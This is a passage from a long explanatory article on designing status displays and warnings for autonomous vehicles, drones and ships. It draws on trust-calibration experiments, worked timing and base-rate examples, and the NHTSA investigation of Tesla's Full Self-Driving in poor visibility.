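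### Showing confidence as it changes

Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem with aircraft icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both lead to a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

In an experiment, Sarter and Schroeder gave some pilots a status display, which described the icing, and others a command display, which told them what to do. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' performance. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and unfamiliar icing. The researchers therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

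A status such as "bridge inspection 59%, limited by visual positioning" gives a robot's operator something to check, such as whether the camera's view is really as poor as reported, while a command such as "abort the inspection" does not. The Qantas crew similarly had reason not to follow the ECAM's instruction to transfer fuel, because they had evidence of damage that the procedure did not account for.

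In *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a continuous confidence display. Thirty flight instructors flew a simulator with a neural-network decision aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its current confidence and how this had changed over time. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which suggests the display helped them recognise when the aid's advice was wrong.

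To see why changing confidence can help, suppose an aid is right 70% of the time (all figures here are invented). In half of all cases it has clear data and is right 95% of the time, and in the other half it has poor data and is right only 45% of the time. The pilot's own judgement is right 60% of the time in either kind of case. If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is always to follow the aid, and she will be right 70% of the time. If the display shows which kind of case she is in, she can follow the aid when it is confident and rely on herself otherwise:

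$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775.$$

But suppose the displayed confidence has nothing to do with whether the aid is right. Half the time she follows advice that is right 70% of the time, and half the time she rejects it in favour of her own 60%:

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.65.$$

An operator can do worse with a confidence display than without one. Before adding one, a designer needs evidence that the system is right more often when its confidence is high.

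*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) describes a study in which 59 Swedish drivers used a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could keep driving itself. They trusted the car less than the group without the display and took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. Drivers may benefit as much from knowing when they can safely look away as from knowing when they need to watch the road.

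Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people who use AI decision support under risk and time pressure need to adjust their trust when its performance fluctuates or it conflicts with other sources. A confidence display helps operators adjust to fluctuations. When sources conflict, they also need to know what the confidence is based on, because a robot with a muddy lidar can report high confidence that the track is clear.

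### One operator and six ships

An operator who supervises several vehicles has even less time for each display. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examines 100 studies of autonomous ships and the people who supervise them from shore. It describes a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six ships in open sea with little traffic. The operator spends about 10 minutes on each ship to inspect every ship once an hour.

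Inspecting six ships for 10 minutes each takes an operator the whole hour. If one ship needs her for 25 minutes, she falls 15 minutes behind on the others. Even if she keeps to the schedule, a fault that occurs just after she leaves a ship and triggers no alarm can go unnoticed for 50 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively, so six could overload her.

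An overall indicator for each ship can help the operator decide which one to inspect next, provided that it reflects what the ship is about to do. Suppose one ship has a degraded radar but nine hours of open water ahead, while another has an unreliable communications link and will enter a busy strait in 20 minutes. The operator should look first at the second ship, because she may soon need to control it through that link. An indicator based only on the severity of the fault may rank the ship with the radar problem first. The display could therefore sort the ships by how long each has before it reaches a part of its route that it may be unable to handle.

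An average over all six ships would be much less useful because it could hide one ship in trouble, just as an average over a robot's vitals can hide one severe problem.

Zhang and colleagues propose a display that changes its level of detail with the operational risk and the operator's workload. It might show only an overview in calm conditions, then add reasons, uncertainty and alternative actions, or switch to instructions for an emergency takeover. This is a sensible response to the six-ship problem, but it is still an untested proposal. It also needs a reliable estimate of the operator's workload, because an underestimate will give her more to read when she is already busy. Keeping each kind of information in a fixed place would at least save her from searching for it whenever the level of detail changes.

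The review also finds that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than they improve trust. This fits the Army experiments, in which trust rose when Boyce and colleagues added reasons but fell slightly when Wright and colleagues added them. According to studies in the review, much of the guidance on trust and transparency for autonomous ships comes from experience and has not been tested, so designers should test a display with their own operators before relying on it.

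### Capability first, cause next, component data on request

These findings suggest the following order for a status display. No experiment described here has tested the whole procedure.

1. **State what the system can do about the operator's next decision.** For the drone, this might be "Survey: ready. Bridge inspection: 59%". Include any condition on which the statement depends, as the Qantas crew's landing distance depended on a dry runway.

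2. **Give the main cause in one line.** "Limited by visual positioning; dust on the camera" lets the operator consider whether cleaning the camera would solve the problem. Leave out a detail such as the age of a reading unless she knows what it implies, or have the software turn it into a conclusion.

3. **Put component data one click away.** The operator should be able to open the capability statement, see which component states and assumptions it uses, and correct any that she knows to be wrong. The software can then recalculate the capability while keeping a record of what she changed.

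4. **Show the component list automatically when the capability is unknown.** The list is then the best information available, but the display should keep the word "unknown" above it so that the operator does not mistake a row of green lights for permission to proceed.

5. **For several vehicles, begin with a list ordered by urgency.** Selecting a vehicle should open its capability statement, and the operator should be able to see why the software placed that vehicle where it did.

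A fault that calls for action within seconds is an exception. If an engine is on fire or a robot is about to roll into a ditch, the display should show the immediate action first and the mission assessment afterwards.

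## Warning the operator in time to act

A status report can be accurate and still come too late. If dust blocks a car's cameras, the driver must know early enough to slow down before the car reaches something the cameras cannot detect. A designer can check whether a warning leaves enough time by adding up every delay between the start of the problem and the end of the manoeuvre that deals with it.

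### A time budget for a car at 30 metres per second

The budget begins when the degradation begins. The car's software needs time to recognise the problem, decide what to do and issue an alert. The driver then has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand what is wrong and get her hands and feet to the controls. The car keeps its speed until she brakes. If $v$ is the speed, $t_{\text{system}}$ the time for recognition, decision and alert, $t_{\text{driver}}$ the driver's response time and $a$ the deceleration under braking, the car needs a distance of

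$$d = v\,(t_{\text{system}} + t_{\text{driver}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its software alerts the driver. She takes 3 seconds to respond, then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². The car travels 90 metres before she brakes and about 64 metres while braking, or 154 metres in all. If the software first takes one second to recognise the problem, then instantly decides to alert her and does so, the car travels another 30 metres, for a total of 184 metres.

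The result depends heavily on the assumed 3 seconds. A driver watching the road with a foot near the brake may need less time, and one reading a message may need much more.

| Driver's response time | Distance before braking | Total to stop | Total with 1 s of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 94 m | 124 m |
| 3 s | 90 m | 154 m | 184 m |
| 5 s | 150 m | 214 m | 244 m |
| 10 s | 300 m | 364 m | 394 m |

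Now suppose that dust cuts the car's detection range to 60 metres, and a lorry has stopped in the car's lane. The car detects the lorry when it is 2 seconds away, too late for an alert to help a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond. Even if the car braked by itself immediately, it would still hit the lorry at about 28 km/h.

The loss of visibility therefore has to trigger the warning, whether or not the car has detected an obstacle. The detection range that triggers it should also depend on speed. Allowing the same 3 seconds for response and 1 second for recognition, a car at 30 m/s should warn its driver when its detection range falls below 184 metres, while a car at 15 m/s need only do so below about 76 metres. A fixed threshold of 100 metres would warn the faster car's driver too late and give the slower car's driver needless warnings.

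This works for fog that thickens gradually, but a car can also drive straight into a dust cloud. If the software takes a second to recognise the dust and the driver takes 3 more to respond, the car will be 120 metres into the cloud before she brakes. The car can reduce the danger by slowing down before she responds. Suppose it starts to slow at a moderate 3 m/s² as soon as the software recognises the dust. It will be doing 21 m/s when the driver takes over, and can then stop in another 32 metres instead of 64. This cuts the total distance it travels into the cloud from 184 metres to 138. But the car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

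Slow robots can have the same problem if their operators are busy elsewhere. Suppose the robot on the forest track moves at 1.5 m/s and its muddy lidar detects obstacles at 15 metres. Its operator is dealing with another robot and takes 20 seconds to answer an alert. The robot on the track would travel 30 metres in that time, too far for her to respond before it reached an obstacle, so it should stop first and then request instructions.

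### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla cars is largely about whether drivers get such warnings in time. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is Tesla software that can drive a car while the driver constantly supervises. Tesla used both cameras and radar to detect what was ahead until mid-2021, when it began to move to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough.

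The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. It describes the suspected problem as the system's failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

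In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, normally its last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new phase, shifts the suspected defect from the driving to the status reporting. NHTSA now suspects that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

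According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in which FSD missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A warning triggered by detecting an obstacle would not have helped, because FSD was not tracking the vehicle ahead.

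Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean only that the driver would have had an earlier alert, and the analysis does not suggest that the update would have changed the other six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

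NHTSA has described what happened in the crashes it reviewed but has not concluded that the cars have a defect. It still refers to an "alleged defect" and says the data "raise concerns" that the system fails both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. It has not established that an earlier alert would have prevented any particular crash. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

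The nine crashes do not show how often the system fails. NHTSA selected them because they happened in poor visibility, so they exclude drives in which the system gave a timely warning and the driver slowed down. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's owner's manual makes the driver responsible for coping with poor visibility. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun or fog can significantly degrade performance, and tells drivers to stay alert. A general warning like this can prepare drivers for trouble, but it cannot alert them when the cameras stop detecting the car in front.

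Tesla also says that it has improved the cameras. According to the summary that closed the first phase of the investigation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if that is right, it may not help with fog or dust.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends the removal of radar by arguing that radar made perception worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he said that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the electric-car news site Electrek reports that Musk conceded in private messages to its editor that cameras with high-resolution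 radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this, saying that such radars were already available.

Musk's argument concerns how well the car perceives the road in general. Even if radar added noise on a clear day, it could still be useful as a check on the cameras. If radar detected a vehicle that the cameras did not show, the car would have a reason to warn the driver, whereas a car with only cameras has to determine from the images alone whether it can see. However, radar sometimes reports objects that aren't there, and each of these could produce a false alarm.

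During the first phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for everything related to it. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the contents are not public, and the title is weak evidence of what they are.

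Outsiders cannot assess most of Tesla's detailed case. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argues that publishing its answers about reduced visibility would help competitors and that hostile parties could use them to smear its brand. A later NHTSA memo, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), records another response that Tesla claimed was entirely confidential.

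### What the investigators want to know

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The document is a useful guide for designing warnings because it splits the time before a crash into intervals much like those in the budget above.

| Part of the budget | What NHTSA asks for |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Time from when the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it |
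| Decision | Time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| Alert | Time from first detection until any alert to the driver |
| Time left for the driver | Time from the alert until disengagement and, for each crash, from the last visibility alert until the crash |
| Driver's response | Data on reaction times, and the effect of hand position and other activities |
| Manoeuvre | Any braking, deceleration or steering by the car at or before disengagement |

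The decision and alert intervals overlap because both start at about the moment of detection, so a designer who added them would count some of the time twice.

The separate intervals show where a car loses time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car takes 2.5 seconds to recognise a dust cloud, alerts the driver half a second later, and crashes 1.5 seconds after the alert. An instant alert would give the driver 2 seconds, which is too few if she needs 3 to begin braking. Faster recognition could save more time. If the software recognised the dust in half a second and the alert still came half a second later, she would have 3.5 seconds. That is enough to begin braking but far from enough to stop, so the designer would know that the car has to slow itself as well.

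NHTSA wants Tesla to provide its reaction-time data along with the criteria it used to recruit the people it tested. The criteria matter because a test driver who expects an alert will probably respond faster than an owner driving home from work. The time budget should use response times from people like the eventual drivers, doing what those drivers will do, and should allow for the slower ones. If only half of drivers respond within 3 seconds, a 3-second budget is too short for the other half.

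The letter also asks for the threshold at which each alert appears, and for counts of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct silences. It requests these for two versions of the detection software, along with the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for ten examples of each triggering condition, selected at random so that a company can't pick the clearest cases.

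Counts of correct detections can be misleading if they ignore time. A detector that recognises dust half a second before a crash adds to the count, even though the warning comes too late for the driver to act. Evaluators should therefore count a detection as a success only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond, and count late detections as misses.

NHTSA also asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Adjusting the alert threshold cannot produce an alert in those conditions, so the car needs another safeguard, such as a rule that keeps FSD off when dust storms are forecast.

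Fifteen of the examples in the letter are public statements by Tesla and Musk. One is a Tesla post saying that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and another is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who has read such posts might take a visibility alert less seriously, or be slower to suspect a problem when there is no alert.

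Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week before, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the full list of driver alerts. Tesla still had to answer the requests for the time intervals, the detection counts and the reasons for changing the alerts by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an overview written after both deadlines, lists the engineering analysis but reports no outcome.

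### Colour, sound and dismissal

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and has requested any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

In cockpits and cars, red commonly means that the operator must act now, while yellow or amber means that she should be aware of a problem and may have to act soon. A sound gets the attention of somebody who isn't looking at the screen. Removing a chime therefore makes little difference to a driver looking at the display, but one looking out of the side window may take many seconds longer to notice the alert. If she doesn't see it for 4 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels another 120 metres.

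Electrek presents the change as the softening of a safety warning, but whether it was sensible depends on the conditions that trigger the alert, which Tesla has not made public. A silent yellow alert would be the better choice if the red alert and chime often came on in light drizzle, when the car could still see 300 metres, but not if the alert appears when the car can see only 60 metres.

A designer can avoid the problem by using different alerts for different amounts of lost visibility. For the car at 30 m/s, which needs 184 metres, a silent yellow message might be enough when the detection range has fallen to 250 metres and is still shrinking. Below 184 metres, the alert should turn red and sound a chime. At 60 metres, the car should also begin to slow down without waiting for the driver. The message should include what the driver needs to do, so "FSD Degraded" should be replaced with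 "Cameras can't see far enough: take over and slow down".

Making an alert more prominent does not guarantee that it works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over Autopilot, a different driver-assistance product, because its controls were not enough to prevent misuse. The remedy included more prominent visual alerts. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy four months later, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

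NHTSA also asks whether drivers can swipe an alert away or turn it off, and why. Letting them silence a repeated sound is reasonable, since a chime that won't stop is distracting. But the dismissal should apply only to the condition the driver has seen. If she swipes away an alert in light mist and the mist becomes thick fog ten minutes later, the car should warn her again. A small symbol should also stay on the screen so that she can tell a dismissed alert from no alert.

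### The cost of warning too often

Lowering a detector's threshold produces earlier warnings and fewer misses, but more false alarms. Because dangerous loss of visibility is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, as the base-rate calculation for faults showed. Drivers may then respond to warnings more slowly or not at all.

A more sensitive detector can therefore lead to fewer responses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensitive detector gives a timely warning in 95 of 100 dangerous dust clouds, but so many false ones elsewhere that drivers act promptly on only 60% of its warnings. A less sensitive detector warns in time in 80 of the 100, and drivers act promptly on 90% of those warnings. The expected numbers of prompt responses are

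$$95 \times 0.60 = 57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 80 \times 0.90 = 72.$$

The sensitive detector would be the better choice only if drivers acted on more than about 76% of its warnings. To measure how often drivers act on them, a designer has to study people who have experienced the false alarms for some time, because testing the detector on recorded images doesn't show how drivers respond.

If the car slows down by itself, false alarms also create a direct risk, because drivers behind may not expect it to brake on a clear road. NHTSA asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowing related to poor visibility, and what trade-offs it made. A change that halves the false alarms may look like an improvement if the additional misses aren't counted.

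Prompts to pay attention, which Tesla drivers call "nags", are annoying but can shorten the driver's response time when a real alert comes. In an email to Tesla, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, raised concerns about drivers relying too much on FSD. She cited Tesla's public statements that updates would "reduce the need for driver attention" and bring fewer nags, and asked how these statements fit with manuals that tell drivers to stay attentive at all times. Fewer prompts would do no harm if drivers stayed just as alert, but if their response time rose from 3 seconds to 5, every warning at 30 m/s would have to come 60 metres earlier.

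### Cues for operators whose reliance looks wrong

A warning system can also respond to what the operator is doing. A continuous display of confidence informs even operators who already use the autonomous system sensibly, and it helps only those who look at it. Alternatively, the warning system can stay silent until the operator seems to be relying on the autonomous system too much or too little, and then prompt her to reconsider.

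Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested this idea in another pothole-inspection experiment, run online with 70 people. Participants could work by hand or rely on a simulated drone. The method inferred from their behaviour whether they trusted the drone too much or too little, and gave them a simple "trust calibration cue" if either seemed true. The cues significantly improved calibration in both cases.

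A participant's behaviour can reveal poor calibration. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone finds 60% of potholes in rain and a participant finds 80% by hand. If she keeps choosing automatic inspection in the rain, she is probably overtrusting the drone. In clear weather the drone finds 95%, so if she still inspects by hand, she is probably undertrusting it. In either case, a cue gives her information she seems to lack. A participant who switches at the right times never sees a cue.

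Because the cues are rare, operators have less reason to tune them out. The cues can also correct undertrust, which ordinary warnings cannot. But an operator may also leave the drone in automatic mode because she is tired or busy, and in that case a cue about its reliability would not help her much.

The method is also harder to apply to a car in a dust cloud. Someone inspecting potholes makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, so the software has several chances to detect a pattern, and a late cue does fairly little harm. A driver at 30 m/s may get only one chance to act, lasting a few seconds. And if the degradation detection system hasn't detected that the cameras are blind, the software won't flag the driver's reliance on them as a mistake.

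Still, a car could adjust its alerts to the driver's behaviour. When visibility falls below the stopping distance and the driver is already watching the road and slowing down, a message on the screen would be enough. If she is looking at her phone, the car should sound a chime and start to slow at once. This would spare attentive drivers many unnecessary chimes without delaying the warning to distracted ones.

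It would also require the car to detect reliably where she is looking. According to Tesla's own manual, Digital Trends notes, the camera that monitors the driver does not work in poor lighting or when sunglasses or a hat hide her eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in glare, which was one of the conditions in the crashes under investigation. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a later version of FSD, which claim that monitoring is now available more often with hats and sunglasses. The notes also say that monitoring is less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds, at which the car travels farthest during each second of delay. Whenever the car cannot detect whether the driver is watching, it should treat her as not watching and use the chime.

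## How one fault changes trust in the rest of the system

A driver who gets several false warnings about her car's cameras may start to ignore those warnings and also to doubt the automatic brakes, even though the brakes work perfectly. Psychologists call it system-wide trust when an operator forms one opinion of the whole system, so that a fault in one part lowers her trust in every part. With component-specific trust, a fault would lower her trust only in the part that failed.

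Most experiments on the subject use automated aids that each monitor a gauge or a picture and indicate to the operator whether there is a problem. The diagnostic software behind a status report does the same job.

### When distrust should spread

Component-specific trust, in which a fault lowers trust only in the part that failed, is correct when the parts fail independently. If they share a possible cause of failure, such as a power supply or a careless mechanic, a fault in one is evidence that the others may be faulty too.

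Suppose a robot's lidar fails and its operator wonders whether the camera is sound (all figures here are invented). One robot in ten comes from a careless workshop, where each sensor has a 30% chance of a fault. In all other robots the chance is 2%. Before the lidar failed, the chance of a camera fault was

$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.048.$$

The lidar had the same chance of a fault, and 0.030 of that 0.048 came from the careless workshop. The chance that this robot came from there is therefore 0.030/0.048, or 62.5%, and the chance of a camera fault is now

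$$0.625 \times 0.30 + 0.375 \times 0.02 = 0.195.$$

When the lidar fails, the operator's estimate of the chance that the camera is also faulty should rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. If she then learns that a branch broke the lidar and missed the camera, her estimate should return to about 5%, because damage from a branch isn't evidence of careless maintenance.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) suggests that a designer may sometimes want system-wide trust, for example in a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. But a message that the plant cannot run safely would also get an operator to shut it down, without leading her to believe that the healthy subsystems are faulty.

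### Two gauges, four gauges, eight gauges

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people steered a simulated unmanned aircraft while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, rather than judge each aid on its own record.

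Keller and Rice also published a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009, usually cited as 2010). According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), its aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it. However, there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half the system and a low opinion of the whole was fairly accurate.

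Later experiments made the unreliable aid a smaller part of the system. In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, removed the steering task, and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread to the other aids. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). One aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the other seven were always right. Participants still treated the aids as a group, and false alarms had a stronger effect than misses.

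### Where distrust stayed with the faulty part

In some older experiments, by contrast, one fault did not reduce trust in the whole system. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants lost trust in that subsystem but not in the other two. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, also using a simulated plant, reports that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

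Lopez and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The plant studies ran over several days, while most later ones gave participants less than an hour with the system, so operators may learn to tell parts apart with experience. Many of the later studies also added time pressure or a second task, and an operator who is steering an aircraft may have no attention left to judge eight parts separately. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly, but both suggest that a fault in one part will lower trust in the others most when operators are new or busy.

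Rice and colleagues tried to replicate this spreading loss of trust in online studies with imagined faults. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Others in each sample imagined the same trip without the fault. Participants then rated the failed device and four others, such as the autopilot or the antilock brakes. The researchers report that trust in the other devices also fell in both scenarios. Of the personal characteristics they measured, only negative feelings about failing automation predicted how much trust a person lost.

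This is weaker evidence than the gauge experiments. The main statistical test averages the failed device with the working ones, so the result could be significant even if participants lost trust only in the failed device. It's also unclear that losing trust in the other devices would be a mistake. A passenger who knows only that an aircraft's masks dropped for no reason has some grounds to wonder about its maintenance.

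### Four drones, one of them unreliable

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports a test in a more realistic setting, funded by the US Air Force. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves. Software on each drone labelled its target "enemy" or "friendly". The student could accept the label at once or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In some groups all four drones were always right, and in others one was right only 70% of the time. Some students knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while the rest had neither.

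Informed students with one unreliable drone rightly gave it the lowest trust ratings. But the statistics in de Visser, Momen and colleagues' *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* show that they also trusted their three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed students whose four drones were all perfect. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw's *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2016), an earlier report of the experiment, adds that the students with the unreliable drone were less accurate and spent longer on the photographs.

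Needless checks take time from other work. Suppose each of four drones labels ten targets, and the operator spends the full 2.5 seconds on each photograph she checks. Checking only the unreliable drone takes her 25 seconds, while checking all four takes 100, and she catches no more errors in the extra 75 seconds.

Students without the information rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Shaw also interprets this as system-wide trust. But the students may simply not have known about the errors, because without feedback they could discover one only by recognising the target in a photograph themselves.

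The result is more telling for the informed students, who knew that three drones never made mistakes and still let the other drone's errors affect their view of them. Outside the laboratory, the same reaction would often be sensible, because four identical drones running the same recognition software would probably share any flaw in it. Shaw notes that trusting each component separately may be more accurate only when the components have different functions.

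### Acting on an alarm and trusting the silence

An operator can trust an aid's alarms without trusting that no alarm means no problem, or the reverse. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for not intervening because there is no alarm. Since "reliance" usually has the broader meaning of leaving a system in control, "reliance on silence" is a clearer term for the second behavior.

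False alarms and misses give an operator reasons to change different behaviours. Suppose an aid monitors a gauge for 100 periods, the gauge shows a real failure in 50 of them, and the aid is wrong in 30. The aid is 70% reliable whether those errors are false alarms or misses.

| Errors of the aid | Alarms that are correct | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 false alarms | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
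| 30 misses | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 |

If the errors are all false alarms, the operator should check before she acts on an alarm but can safely ignore the gauge when the aid is silent. If they are all misses, she should act on every alarm immediately and monitor the gauge between alarms. She can't tell which to do from "70% reliable" alone, so a display should show the rates of false alarms and misses separately.

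*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* describes an experiment in which 88 people did a simulated flight task with signalling systems that were 90% or 60% reliable. The false-alarm rate affected whether people acted on an alarm (compliance), but not whether they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong (reliance).

The division is less clear when several aids work side by side. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) examined how distrust spreads across eight gauges, with one aid at 70% and seven perfect aids. False alarms and misses both affected how participants treated the perfect aids, and false alarms had the greater effect on both compliance and reliance. So a camera monitor that raises false alarms could make a driver slower to act on a real brake warning and more likely to check the brakes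 when there is no warning. The difference may be even larger in ordinary use, because a person who investigates a false alarm discovers the error, while a miss can go unnoticed.

Designers should weigh the benefit of fewer false alarms against the risk of more misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, concludes that systems prone to misses are harmful and that some extra false alarms are justified. Alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

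A designer can also show with each alarm how likely it is to be right. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students radar images for one second each, then an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. The stated confidence matched how often targets really appeared. With clear images, students reported a target about as often as they should have:

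| Stated confidence | Images with a target, of 24 | Average number of targets reported |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 |

They did not always pick the right images, though. With poor images and 75% confidence, they reported a target in 81% of the images that had none, compared with 57% without an aid. Some of this is reasonable, because always answering "target" at that confidence level will be right three times in four. It becomes dangerous if the operator stops looking at the image. With poor images, students also complied more with an aid described to them as an advanced "expert" system than with one described as obsolete, at both 50% and 75% confidence. The way an aid is described can therefore raise compliance even if its advice is no better.

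### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether making the parts of a system seem more separate would stop distrust from spreading between them. Giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes had not worked in an earlier experiment, so their study used voices instead. In it, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure.

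| Average trust (0 to 100) | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living-room lights. With one voice, trust in the other rooms changed as well, but it went up. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the single voice encouraged people to trust or distrust the system as a whole, while the four voices encouraged them to judge each component separately.

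The single voice produced better-calibrated trust. The other rooms worked perfectly throughout, so trust of 65 matched their performance better than trust of 42. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but prefer their own, because trust in unchanged rooms should not depend on a fault elsewhere. Designers should care more about whether trust matches capability than about whether it stays constant.

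The single assistant had shown that it would report a failure, which may have made its reports of success in the other rooms more believable, but the experiment did not test this explanation. In the house with four voices, three of the assistants never had a failure to report. If the explanation is right, correctly reporting a fault can justify more trust in the system's other reports.

The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. The stakes were also very low, since a student could set any light by hand and lost nothing if the light was wrong. A designer should not assume that separate voices would change what the operator of a damaged aircraft does.

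### Cause, unaffected functions and recovery

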